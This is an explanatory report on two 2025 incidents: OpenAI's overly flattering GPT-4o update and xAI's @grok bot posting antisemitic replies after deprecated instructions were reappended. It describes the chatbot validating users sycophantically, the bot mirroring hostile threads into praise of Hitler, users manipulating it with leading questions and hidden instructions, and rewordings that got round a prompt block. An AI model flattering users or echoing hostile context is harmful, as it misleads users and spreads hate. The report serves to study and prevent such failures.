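None of the three included a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people dislike being told off. OpenAI's users were comparing HH with a model that was already agreeable, rather than choosing between praise and condemnation.

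In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and choose which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic one received 54.6% of the choices, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. This is probably the closest of these experiments to a side-by-side preference test.

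Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Most of them talked to one of the three types of chatbot every other day about personal matters, and the rest used none. People with the sycophantic chatbot consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards. But they reported less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than people with the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The difference is small, and the researchers had planned the measure only as exploratory. Still, ratings of individual conversations would miss this sort of downside, because those ratings were higher for the sycophantic chatbot.

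Other experiments have found no preference for extra sycophancy. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The version told to put accuracy first got the lowest ratings, averaging 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the version with no instruction. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the one with no instruction. With only about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small benefit. The researchers also could not tell whether people disliked the accurate version's disagreement or its tone.

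A much larger study found that extra sycophancy slightly reduced approval. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each, drawn from 30 tasks such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants stated their initial leaning on each decision, then either talked to a chatbot or went straight to the decision. The ordinary chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the person's initial leaning. For a more sycophantic version, the gap was 59 points. On a five-point scale, participants rated the more sycophantic version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again, though this result was only weakly significant.

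Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already have brought their models close to the level of flattery that users like best. If so, HH may have won its A/B test because it was better in other ways. In their study, switching from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised the usefulness rating by 0.18 points, more than twice as much as the extra sycophancy lowered it. Users could therefore have mildly disliked HH's flattery and still preferred HH overall.

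Flattery learned from users' clicks may also be more appealing than flattery produced by a researcher's instruction, since training strengthens whatever users reward. The subject may matter too, since people chose sycophantic chatbots when discussing their own lives but not when making decisions in an economics experiment. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right for HH, but under any of them the A/B test could give a good overall score to a model with a serious fault.

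### Two accounts of the internal warning

Hands-on testing, or the "vibe check", could have caught problems that the scores didn't show. Willison (2025), a software developer who blogs about language models, took OpenAI's description of it as further evidence that the whole AI industry "runs on 'vibes'". The testers' impressions were right in this case, but OpenAI and The New York Times differ on how clear the warning was.

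| | OpenAI, May 2025 | The New York Times, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What testers noticed | Some felt the behaviour was "slightly" off; some were more concerned about tone and style | HH was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users with over-the-top language |
| Whether they called it sycophancy | Not explicitly, as part of hands-on testing | The Model Behavior team created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy |
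| Why OpenAI launched | Users who tried the model had responded well | Performance metrics, including how often users returned, outweighed the team's concerns |
| Source | The company's own review | Interviews with more than 40 current and former employees; three described the Slack channel |

The accounts do not strictly contradict each other. A team could discuss sycophancy on Slack without entering the word in the formal test results, and OpenAI also says it had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The change in tone mentioned in its statement could refer to over-the-top language. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the Slack channel before the launch decision, but they do not say when the team created the channel or who read it.

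The difference matters for deciding what went wrong. If testers reported only a vague feeling, OpenAI lacked a way to turn it into a specific concern. If a team had already identified the problem and told the people responsible for the launch, those people gave more weight to user metrics than to the warning.

The newspaper's account is more detailed, and several employees support its central claim. But some of them spoke anonymously, and people whose warnings turned out to be right may remember them as clearer than they were. OpenAI has an interest in describing the warning as vague, but it volunteered that it had overruled its own testers. Internal documents could settle the matter, and in June 2026 a coalition of US state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI for records on model sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tom's Hardware.

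### The decision to launch

OpenAI had a reasonable case for releasing the update. Hands-on testing depends partly on taste, and people who have spent months with one version of a model may find any change in its manner odd. If a company held back every update that felt slightly off to its staff, it might release very little, and what it did release would suit its staff better than its users. In April, the offline scores were good, real users liked HH, and nobody had a measurement that counted against releasing it.

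Some invented numbers show why launching could look sensible. Suppose one update in ten has a serious behavioural fault, and testers complain about 80% of faulty updates and 30% of sound ones. A complaint then raises the chance of a fault from 10% to 23%. If the update also does well in an A/B test, as 90% of sound updates but only 30% of faulty ones do, the chance falls to 9%.

That calculation is reasonable for a fault that annoys users, such as slow or confusing answers. But an update that flatters too much may do just as well in the A/B test as a sound one. A good result then gives the company no information about the fault, and the chance stays at 23%. OpenAI's mistake, on this view, was to count users' approval as evidence against the testers' complaint, when users would also be expected to approve of a model that flattered them too much.

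OpenAI describes a choice between launching the update and withholding it because of the testers' subjective concerns. It could also have delayed the launch long enough to compare HH with GG on the published sycophancy tests. OpenAI doesn't explain in either account why it didn't, or mention a deadline that would have ruled out a delay. Delaying would have postponed whatever improvements HH offered, while launching exposed hundreds of millions of people to a possible fault.

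OpenAI concluded that launching was "the wrong call". It wrote that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other checks and that it should have paid closer attention. It promised to let such concerns block future launches, but did not say who had decided to launch this one. In July 2025 Georgetown Law listed that among its open questions, along with what score an update needed to pass. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Turley was overseeing the update, but not who gave the final approval.

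## How added instructions led Grok to post antisemitism

OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering by training new weights, but xAI attributes the @grok bot's antisemitic posts of 8 July 2025 to eleven short instructions that a software update had added to the bot's input the night before. The instructions explain most of what happened that day, but not some milder antisemitic replies from the weekend before. Elon Musk also offered other explanations that week.

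### What the bot posted

Many of the worst replies came from arguments about the Texas floods. After Grok identified the woman in the screenshot as "Cindy Steinberg" and remarked on her surname, users asked what it meant. CBS News reports that Grok replied that people with such names, "often Jewish", kept turning up in extreme left-wing activism. According to Czopek, when someone asked why Hitler would be effective against the supposed problem, Grok described rounding people up, taking away their rights and sending them to camps.

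The name "MechaHitler" apparently came from a user who offered Grok a choice of two names. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *No, Grok, No* that describing this as Grok "proclaiming" itself MechaHitler is only a bit of a stretch, because Grok could have picked the other name and instead praised this one.

Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour, according to the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), which members of Congress wrote and Senator John Hickenlooper's office published. Grok also gave offensive replies that were not antisemitic. NPR reports that users got it to write violent rape narratives, and Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) reports that it insulted Turkey's president and Polish politicians.

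The bot's answers also varied with who was asking. According to a post Mowshowitz quotes, it told Jewish users it opposed "genocidal" solutions. He also notes that it still blamed Donald Trump for gutting the National Weather Service. A model with a fixed far-right outlook would probably have been more consistent. The variation suggests that the conversation strongly influenced each reply, as xAI's explanation would predict.

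### The old instructions

xAI's *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025), a thread on X, dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. It changed code "upstream" of the bot, which means code that runs before the model writes a reply. xAI says the change unintentionally appended a set of deprecated instructions, meaning old ones that the company had stopped using. It blames three of them, which told the bot:

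- to tell it like it is, without fear of offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of the post and "reflect that in your response"
- to reply "just like a human", keep the reply engaging and avoid repeating what the post already said

According to xAI, these lines sometimes caused the bot to ignore its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and also made it reinforce any leanings users had already brought out in a thread, including hate speech. The company singles out the line about tone, which it says led the bot to stay consistent with earlier posts when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

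That line undermined a protection the usual instruction hierarchy is meant to provide. Other people's posts normally have no authority, so a model should read them for information and ignore any commands in them. But here the developer told the model to match the manner of those posts. A hostile post could therefore shape the reply without containing any command, even if the model followed the hierarchy perfectly.

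xAI says it found the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". Ablations are far cheaper for instructions than for training, because nobody has to retrain anything. An engineer can take a thread that produced a bad reply, delete one instruction, and run the model again on the same thread. Since a model's replies vary by chance, each version needs many runs. xAI published no results, but invented ones show how such a test works:

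| Old instructions in the input | Bad replies in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| All eleven | 20 |
| All except the line on tone | 4 |
| All except the line on offending people | 6 |
| All except the line forbidding links | 19 |
| None | 1 |

Removing the line forbidding links makes no clear difference, since a drop from 20 bad replies to 19 could easily be chance. Removing the line on tone prevents 16 bad replies, and removing the line on offending people prevents 14. Those add up to 30, but there were only 20 bad replies to prevent, so in this example the two lines cause most of the harm together. A similar interaction may be why xAI blamed several lines instead of one.

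However, every run in the table uses the same model and the same published system prompt, so the test cannot show whether either one made the bot unusually sensitive to the old instructions. To find out, xAI would have to try the instructions with a different model or an earlier prompt, and it has not said whether it did.

The eight instructions that xAI did not blame may have contributed too. The bot had to mention any news or backstory related to a post, which could help explain why a request to identify a woman led to an accusation about the floods. It could not give links or citations, so readers couldn't easily see where a claim came from. It also had to be "maximally based", internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions. Mowshowitz records that in the "MechaHitler" reply, the bot described that name as "engineered for maximum based output". The similar wording is weak outside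 evidence that the old instructions, or something like them, were in the model's context.

### How one thread escalated

The "Steinberg" replies are the clearest example of how a conversation could get worse. xAI has not published the full text that the model received, but the posts are enough to reconstruct part of it.

1. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg wrote that the children who had died at a Christian summer camp in the floods were "future fascists". A post in Mowshowitz's collection describes the account as a fake with stolen and AI-generated photos.
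2. A user asked the bot to identify a woman in a screenshot. The model's context now held the question, the image, the earlier posts in the thread and anything the bot's software had fetched. Several users noted, according to CBS News, that the bot seemed to be drawing on far-right troll accounts.
3. The old instructions told the bot to match the tone of the post and bring in related news. It named Steinberg, accused her of celebrating the deaths, and added "every damn time", a phrase antisemites use about Jewish surnames. The user had only asked who she was.
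4. Other users asked what the phrase meant. The bot's own reply was now part of the context, and it defended the remark as a nod to a "pattern-noticing meme".
5. Andrew Torba drew attention to the replies with approval. Under his post, a user asked which historical figure could best deal with "this problem". The question did not spell out the problem, so the model had to infer it from the conversation. It answered that Hitler would "spot the pattern" and act "every damn time".
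6. Users pressed the bot to justify that answer, and it described the camps.

The answer about Hitler reuses phrases from the bot's earlier replies, as one would expect if each reply became part of the input for the next. A language model continues the text it is given, so another hostile reply becomes more likely once that text contains several from @grok. Admitting a mistake did not remove the earlier replies from the context, and CBS News reports that the bot several times admitted misidentifying the woman and then went back to antisemitic comments about Steinberg, sometimes in the same conversation.

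The bot could also pick up phrases from its own posts in other threads, because its software can search the web and X. Grok 4, the next version of the model, did something similar soon afterwards. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet and found the viral "MechaHitler" posts, according to an xAI statement that Willison quotes. xAI has not said whether this happened between threads on 8 July, but it would help explain why "every damn time" appeared in so many of them.

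Screenshots are imperfect evidence. Mowshowitz warns that a message to the bot can contain invisible instructions, so users may have done more to elicit a reply than a screenshot shows. Users also had unlimited attempts and shared the worst results. If only one attempt in 500 had worked, 5,000 attempts would still have produced about ten shocking replies. But repeated attempts and selective sharing can't easily explain a trope that appeared 100 times in an hour.

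### Tone mirroring in a million posts

Researchers have found the same kind of copying in the bot's ordinary use. For *@GROKSET*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected 1,098,394 posts from 182,707 threads involving the bot between March and early October 2025. An automatic toxicity detector flagged 366 of the bot's replies (0.09%), and three people then read them all.

The bot rarely produced toxic replies unprompted. Some toxic replies followed a request to adopt a persona. At one user's request, the bot translated a message of condolence about floods in Nepal into the style of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In other replies, it mirrored a user's aggression or slang. After a user swore at it with a slur, it gave an accurate but profane explanation of why a dead animal's feet twitch in boiling water. Migliarini and colleagues conclude that the model treated a style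 as a valid instruction, even when the style conflicted with its safety rules.

This supports xAI's claim that a thread's tone could influence the tone of the bot's replies. It does not show how often that happened, because the reviewers read only flagged replies and did not count how many hostile threads got a polite answer. Some hostile threads did get one. In one thread, a user asked how an anime character would handle "jewish subversion" in her kingdom, and the bot played along with the character but objected that the phrase belonged to real-world conspiracy theories. The dataset also does not show whether the bot would mirror users without being told to, because xAI has not said when it retired the old instructions, and some of the flagged replies date from March.

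The study also provides very little evidence about 8 July. The detector flagged no identity attacks, even though the study period includes that day. One reason is that the data exclude posts deleted before the researchers could collect them, and xAI deleted many of the worst. Migliarini and colleagues therefore call their toxicity rate a conservative lower bound. They had also halved their sampling in July, to about 150 conversations every six hours, which would give around 400 for the 16 hours of the episode. In addition, the detector mostly caught obscene language. It might not have scored "Every damn time" as toxic, because the phrase's antisemitic meaning depends on what readers know about it.

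### What had changed before 7 July

xAI had been publishing the bot's system prompt since May, after an earlier incident. Over the weekend of 4 July it added two lines that drew attention. They told the bot to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* has the "politically incorrect" instruction in place by Sunday, 6 July. Lucas Hansen of CivAI dated the change to Monday, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, reports. Both may be right, since eWeek describes several prompt updates between Sunday and Tuesday.

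Many people at first blamed the "politically incorrect" line because it was the only obvious likely cause they could read. The old instructions were not in the published prompt, and xAI did not disclose them until 12 July. The company soon restored a line much like the public one it had removed. This suggests xAI did not consider the line very dangerous on its own, though it may have wanted the line's political effect enough to accept the risk.

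The New York Times ran the closest thing to an independent test of the public prompts. According to The Decoder, reporters put 41 political questions to Grok through xAI's API, using system prompts from different dates. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to say under the May prompt, but under the 6 July prompt it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions, although its answers on abortion and discrimination still leaned left.

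So changing the prompt was enough to change the political slant of Grok's answers. But the reporters asked ordinary survey questions, with no hostile thread in the context, and The Decoder does not report that their test reproduced the praise for Hitler. Mowshowitz doubted that the public line could have caused that praise. He was "very confident" that adding the line to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would have had no such effect. He also quotes Wyatt Walls, who tests language models, on a larger edit two days earlier that had removed instructions to treat posts on X and web search results with caution. Without those instructions, the model might have treated a troll's post as more credible.

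The timing of the bot's replies about Hollywood is a bigger problem for xAI's account. The thread began with a viral post that said films were almost impossible to enjoy "once you know". When a user asked what there was to know, the bot listed propaganda, anti-white stereotypes and forced diversity. Another user asked whether this was true, and it said yes. Then someone asked whether a particular group was putting these themes into films, and the bot named Jewish executives. *Musk breaks silence on Grok's Nazi bender* (Axios, 2025) dates that reply to 5 July, and *'Improved' Grok criticizes Democrats and Hollywood's 'Jewish executives'* (Ha, 2025) had reported on the replies by 6 July.

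The thread escalated much like the one about Steinberg, with each question building on the bot's previous answer. But it took place two days before the update that xAI blames, and apparently before the "politically incorrect" line was added. Leading questions might have been enough to get such answers from Grok at any time, although eWeek reports that in June Grok had described claims of "Jewish control" of the media as antisemitic. One possible cause is the improvement Musk announced on 4 July, when he said xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". The company has not said what that improvement was.

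Some evidence suggests that other habits also started early. Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council said on 8 July that the bot had used "every damn time" hundreds of times and that this was not new. He blamed prompts from "a few days ago". But Axios doesn't report when those earlier uses occurred, and hundreds could have accumulated in the hours after the update.

The old instructions therefore explain the severity of the 8 July replies much better than they explain the replies' general direction. On 5 July the bot mostly attributed its claims about Hollywood to "critics", but by 8 July it was recommending Hitler in its own voice. The change fits the timing of the update, and xAI says nothing comparable happened in its other products.

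### Musk's explanations

On 9 July Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and "too eager to please and be manipulated". This resembles the diagnosis of sycophancy in GPT-4o, although xAI attributes Grok's July behaviour to instructions and OpenAI attributes GPT-4o's to training. Musk's explanation fits Grok's reply under Torba's post well, since the user was clearly trying to get it to name Hitler. It is less convincing for the remark about Steinberg's surname, because the user had asked for an identification and Grok added a slur.

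Musk later gave a more specific explanation, blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate the bot, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. In software, a regression is a change that makes something worse, often by bringing back an old fault. This fits xAI's account that old instructions returned by accident. It also shows that manipulation was not a complete explanation, because users could exploit the bot only after xAI had made that easier.

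On 12 July, the day xAI published its thread, Musk wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". A foundation model is the large model underneath a product, so he was blaming the model's weights and training data. xAI had just said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", as quoted in The Verge's *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown*.

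The two statements can both be true. xAI was explaining what changed on the night of 7 July, while Musk seems to have been complaining that the model was hard to steer politically in general. In the same post, he wrote that it was surprisingly hard to avoid both "woke" answers and "mechahitler". A model cannot produce antisemitic memes unless it has learned them or they appear in its context. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told NPR that the replies didn't surprise him, because developers first train such models on unfiltered internet data. Czopek adds that Grok's training data included posts from X. On this view, Grok had already learned the material, and the instructions made it more likely to repeat it.

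Musk had already made nearly the same complaint in June, so it was not a finding from the investigation. He said then that foundation models trained on uncorrected data contained "far too much garbage", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge*. At the time, he was objecting mainly to answers he considered too left-wing. Bad training data also can't explain the timing by itself, since the data behind a given set of weights does not change overnight.

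### Whether xAI had changed the model

Several outsiders suspected that Grok's weights had changed. The American Prospect (2025) reports that experts thought Musk was almost certainly fine-tuning Grok, editing its system prompt, or both. In June, Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training, and some replied with Holocaust denial. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read considers whether xAI had trained Grok on those replies. He thinks a prompt edit alone is rarely enough to change a bot's personality so completely, but notes that retraining is slow and expensive.

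Another theory was that the bot was already running Grok 4, which xAI launched on 9 July. Click2Houston's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok gets an update* (2025) reports that Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thought this likely. Walls found another clue in a reply about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which the bot wrote in the first person as if it were Musk. After the launch, users discovered that Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. Read suggests that a model trained to identify with Musk might also copy his politics.

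An early launch of a newer model would explain why the bot's replies changed over the weekend of 4 July, but not why the worst replies came on 8 July, unless the old instructions also played a part. The behaviour of the private Grok app does not settle the question either. Mowshowitz found no reports that the app had gone wrong, and xAI says the same. If the app and the bot shared one set of weights, this strongly supports xAI's account, because the difference between them was in the instructions and the threads. If the bot was secretly running a newer model, the app would have stayed normal because it was not running that model.

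The bot's own statements are not good evidence for choosing between these theories, because a language model can't reliably report how its developer has changed it. During the episode it called itself Grok 3 and blamed "an earlier model iteration". In another post it said that Musk's "recent tweaks" had "dialed down the woke filters", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk blames user prompts for Grok's wave of anti-Semitic posts*. Many users took this as a confession, but the bot could have found Musk's announcement of an update on X.

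A fairly simple experiment could separate the main explanations by running the threads from 8 July through the bot's June and July models, each with and without the old instructions. If only the instructions mattered, both models would produce antisemitic replies only with them. If xAI had changed the model in some harmful way, the July model would produce more such replies than the June model in both conditions, or the instructions would affect it more.

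xAI published the text of the old instructions, so outsiders can run part of this comparison on any Grok model they can access. They can't be sure it is the model that produced the replies, and they don't have the complete input for any reply, including the posts that the software fetched. The wording of the instructions is also slightly uncertain, because xAI's thread quotes the line about offending people in two different forms. xAI has the records needed to run the full comparison. It has said which lines it considers responsible, but not how often the bot produced antisemitic replies with or without them.

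## Why xAI's tests did not stop the change

OpenAI tested its April update in several ways, none of which measured sycophancy. It is unclear whether xAI tested its July update at all. xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* describes a fairly thorough procedure for new models, but the 7 July change did not involve a new model.

### The procedure xAI describes

xAI says a new version of Grok goes through three stages before it answers people on X:

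1. Staff test the model alone for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". xAI doesn't define hygiene, but it presumably means basic good behaviour.
2. They connect the model to the bot's software, which supplies the system prompt, the thread and tools such as search.
3. They run end-to-end tests and red-teaming on the whole system, checking its truthfulness and behaviour. This includes trying the bot's system prompt and tools against "the distribution of personas on X", meaning the range of people who might tag it.

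The end-to-end tests could have caught the July fault, because they send text through the same software as a live request. A tester posing as an extremist would have had a good chance of getting an extremist reply. But xAI says it runs these tests when a new model is about to go live. On 7 July it changed the code around the model, and the change altered the model's instructions.

In the statement, xAI also makes the broader claim that it follows standard testing procedures before releasing "changes to @grok". The code update was one of those changes, but xAI has not said whether it tested it. It may have run no tests, run tests with too few hostile threads, or tested a copy of the bot that didn't pick up the old instructions. xAI also hasn't said what the update was for, so outsiders can't judge how risky it looked. An engineer who changes how a bot loads images, for example, will normally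 check that the images load and has no particular reason to check the bot's opinions.

In a letter that Senator Hickenlooper's office published, members of Congress asked xAI what tests it completes before a public update, whether any cover antisemitism or violence against Jews, and whether staff saw warning signs before the May and July updates. They set a deadline of 11 August 2025. Their July questions concern the update of 4 July, but xAI had dated the fault to 7 July more than a week before they wrote, so it could have answered those questions fully without mentioning the code change.

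### Two earlier warnings

Grok's instructions had already caused xAI trouble twice that year. The first case was the February instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Czopek reports that Grok revealed it when users asked who spread the most misinformation on X and told it to show its reasoning. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed a former OpenAI employee who "hadn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports Babuschkin's statement that the employee had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone to confirm it. He also said that Musk was not involved and that "the system is working as it should", since users had spotted the line and xAI had removed it at once.

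That defence relies on the public to review instructions after they go live. Mowshowitz's *Grok Grok* (2025) credits xAI with admitting the change and reversing it quickly, but objects that a company whose newcomers can change the system prompt on their own has a problem with its culture, whether or not the newcomer had absorbed it. The post also describes another hasty fix from the same week. A line that appeared in the prompt on 21 February blocked Grok's answer to one viral question, but slight rewordings got round it. Testing a few rewordings first would have exposed the weakness.

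The fault in May was easier to detect, because almost any question would have revealed it before release. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the @grok bot's prompt. For several hours, the bot replied to questions about baseball, video games and the renaming of a streaming service by bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory that Musk has often promoted. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?". Newsday (2025) reports that she got the same answer as everyone else and concluded that someone had hard-coded it and made it appear far more often than intended.

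xAI called the edit an "unauthorized modification" that told the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. It said that whoever made it had circumvented the existing review process for prompt changes. As VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* points out, the company did not name anyone or explain how the edit got past review. It promised three things:

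- to publish Grok's system prompts, so that the public could comment on every change
- to add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
- to set up a team monitoring Grok's answers around the clock, for incidents that automated systems missed

Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* said xAI's promises were welcome if the company kept them. It also noted that xAI had just missed its own deadline for publishing a finished AI safety framework.

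Stricter review of prompt edits was a sensible response to both incidents, because in each case an employee had reportedly changed the prompt without proper approval. It offered much less protection in July. By xAI's account, a code update unintentionally restored the old instructions, so a reviewer who looked only at prompt edits would have had nothing to review. xAI has not said whether anyone reviewed the code.

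Later accounts sometimes confuse xAI's May and July incidents. In a 2026 paper for CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, Neumann and colleagues write that xAI blamed "unauthorized changes" to the system prompt for the July hate speech, but xAI gave that explanation for the May incident. The difference matters for prevention because restricting who can edit a prompt may stop a rogue employee but won't stop an authorised update from having a side effect.

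### What the published prompts left out

xAI kept its first promise by posting prompts for the Grok app and the @grok bot on GitHub, a site where developers share code. xAI lists the repository's main language as Jinja, which developers use to write templates. A template contains fixed text, along with gaps and conditions that a program fills in when a request arrives. The published file is therefore only one ingredient of what the model reads, and other code can add text before or after it without changing the file.

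Suppose, for example, that the bot's program joins the published prompt to the thread, and inserts a block of old instructions between them if a setting called "legacy" is on. The setting has been off for months. An engineer then changes how the program reads its settings, and the program mistakenly treats "legacy" as on. The published prompt has not changed, but the model now receives eleven extra instructions. xAI has not described its code in this much detail, though it says that "deprecated code" had appended the text.

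Nobody could have found the problem by reading xAI's repository of published prompts. xAI blamed three lines, and Willison reports in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one of them, about not being afraid to offend politically correct people, appears nowhere in the repository's history.

Another part of the old instructions had been public. According to Newsday, the prompts on GitHub on 15 May told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. The same wording was in the block that returned in July. It may already have caused trouble on 15 May, when Grok said it was sceptical that the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that a broad instruction to distrust mainstream narratives could have had this effect, but xAI had not said whether the reply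 was connected with the unauthorised edit. xAI did not include the scepticism line among the three lines it blamed for the July episode. By then, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, the public prompt had a newer instruction to assume that media viewpoints were biased, so anyone comparing the May and July files would have thought the old wording was gone.

Earlier signs suggested that the public prompts did not fully explain Grok's answers. The Decoder reports that in April, Grok still avoided criticizing Musk and Trump as it once had, although xAI had withdrawn the February instruction and said the prompt was unchanged. The outlet suspected further training or some adjustment of the model's output. When someone called for openness about such controls, Babuschkin replied "Good point". In July, when Grok began giving partisan answers about the Democrats, a user quoted by Mowshowitz said the published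 prompts hadn't changed and suspected the system that fetches sources.

That user may have been looking at an outdated file. Willison says xAI updated the repository by hand, and recommends updating it automatically whenever a new prompt goes live. Automatic updates would have removed the delay between changing a prompt and publishing it. They would not have helped on 7 July unless xAI also published the instructions as the model received them, after all the code had run.

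Publishing system prompts is more useful when the edits are deliberate. On 15 July, xAI changed Grok 4's prompt to stop the model from searching for Musk's opinions. The company posted the change, so Willison (2025) could point readers to the new line, which told Grok to base its responses on independent analysis.

### Checking the text the model receives

To catch a fault like July's before release, xAI would have needed to check the assembled prompt, meaning the complete text that reaches the model. The check could run on every update to the bot, including those that appear to have nothing to do with its instructions:

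1. Run the new code on a private copy of the bot and log the exact text it sends to the model. The log must record the text at the last moment before the model reads it, or a later piece of code could still add something.
2. Compare the instructions in the log with the approved version. A program can allow for parts that should vary, such as the date and the user's post, and flag any other line that is new, missing or changed.
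3. Replay a fixed set of hostile threads through the old and new code, and compare the replies. The set should include saved copies of any posts and web pages the bot would fetch, so that a difference in replies doesn't come from a difference in search results.
4. Hold the update until someone has explained any unexpected text and any rise in bad replies.

Comparing the texts takes little effort and requires no judgement about what counts as antisemitic. In July it would have revealed eleven lines that were not in the approved prompt. It would have worked even if the engineer did not know that the update could affect the instructions, as long as the private copy had the same settings as the live bot.

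Replaying threads takes more care because a model's replies vary and most threads are harmless. Suppose the bot gives a bad reply in 20% of hostile threads with the old instructions and 1% without them, the same invented rates as in the ablation example. Suppose also that one thread in 250 in ordinary traffic is hostile, which is close to the share of requests involving harassment in the spring 2025 sample, and that the other threads never produce a bad reply.

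| Test | Chance of flagging a harmless update | Chance of flagging the July update |
|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary threads, flag any bad reply | 2% | 33% |
| 20 hostile threads, flag any bad reply | 18% | 99% |
| 20 hostile threads, flag two or more bad replies | 2% | 93% |

The 500 ordinary threads would contain only about two hostile ones, so the test would probably miss the fault. xAI's own procedure could have this weakness if testing against "the distribution of personas on X" means sampling users in proportion to their numbers. Twenty well-chosen hostile threads are much more likely to catch the fault, and requiring two bad replies keeps false alarms down. Real hostile threads would vary in how likely they were to produce a bad reply, so xAI would want more than twenty, and would need to add new ones as users found new ways to provoke the bot.

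xAI had the means to do this. After shutting the bot down, it ran simulations of the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, to confirm that it had fixed the fault. It could not have replayed those particular threads before 8 July, of course, since they did not yet exist. But the bot had been answering strangers in public for months, and the May incident had given xAI a reason to start a collection of difficult threads. Software teams routinely keep such collections, called regression tests, and rerun them after each change to make sure that old faults have not returned.

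Outsiders can do a version of this too. The New York Times tested successive published prompts and found quite specific changes. The Decoder reports that on 8 July Grok said there were "potentially infinite" genders, while by 11 July it said there were scientifically only two. The Times also tried a version of Grok sold to businesses without the editorial instructions, which gave much more neutral answers. But its reporters could replay only the prompts xAI had published, so their test would not have included the old instructions unless they added the text themselves.

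Comparing the public prompt with the approved text would not have flagged the line about "politically incorrect" claims, because xAI had added it deliberately. Only replaying threads could have shown how the line affected the bot's replies. Even Mowshowitz, who doubted that the line had caused the praise for Hitler, argued that xAI should test such changes first.

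## Who noticed each change, and from what signals

Users noticed both faults and posted evidence before either company acknowledged a problem. Grok's replies drew complaints quickly because anyone on X could read them. ChatGPT's flattery became a scandal only after a weekend of screenshots, although OpenAI had received a warning in March.

### The emails OpenAI received in March

In March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders got a series of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them better than any human had and believed it was revealing cosmic secrets to them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Altman forwarded the emails to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said this got the new behaviour "on our radar".

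These people were not using HH, which reached the public only in late April. Some may not have been using GG either, since it came out in late March. Their emails were easy to misread because the writers were delighted with ChatGPT.

OpenAI had no routine way to find out how many other users were having such conversations. Its investigations team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but the company was not yet searching for signs of self-harm or psychological distress. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 users and ran a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. That doesn't prove ChatGPT harmed them, since unhappy people may use it more. OpenAI also couldn't rely on a one-off study to detect when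 a new version made things worse.

### From the first screenshots to Sunday 27 April

OpenAI began releasing the HH update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday, when Altman announced on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Complaints started right away. One user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". In the best-known example, ChatGPT said a plan to sell excrement on a stick was genius and suggested investing $30,000. Willison linked to the prompt behind that reply so readers could try it.

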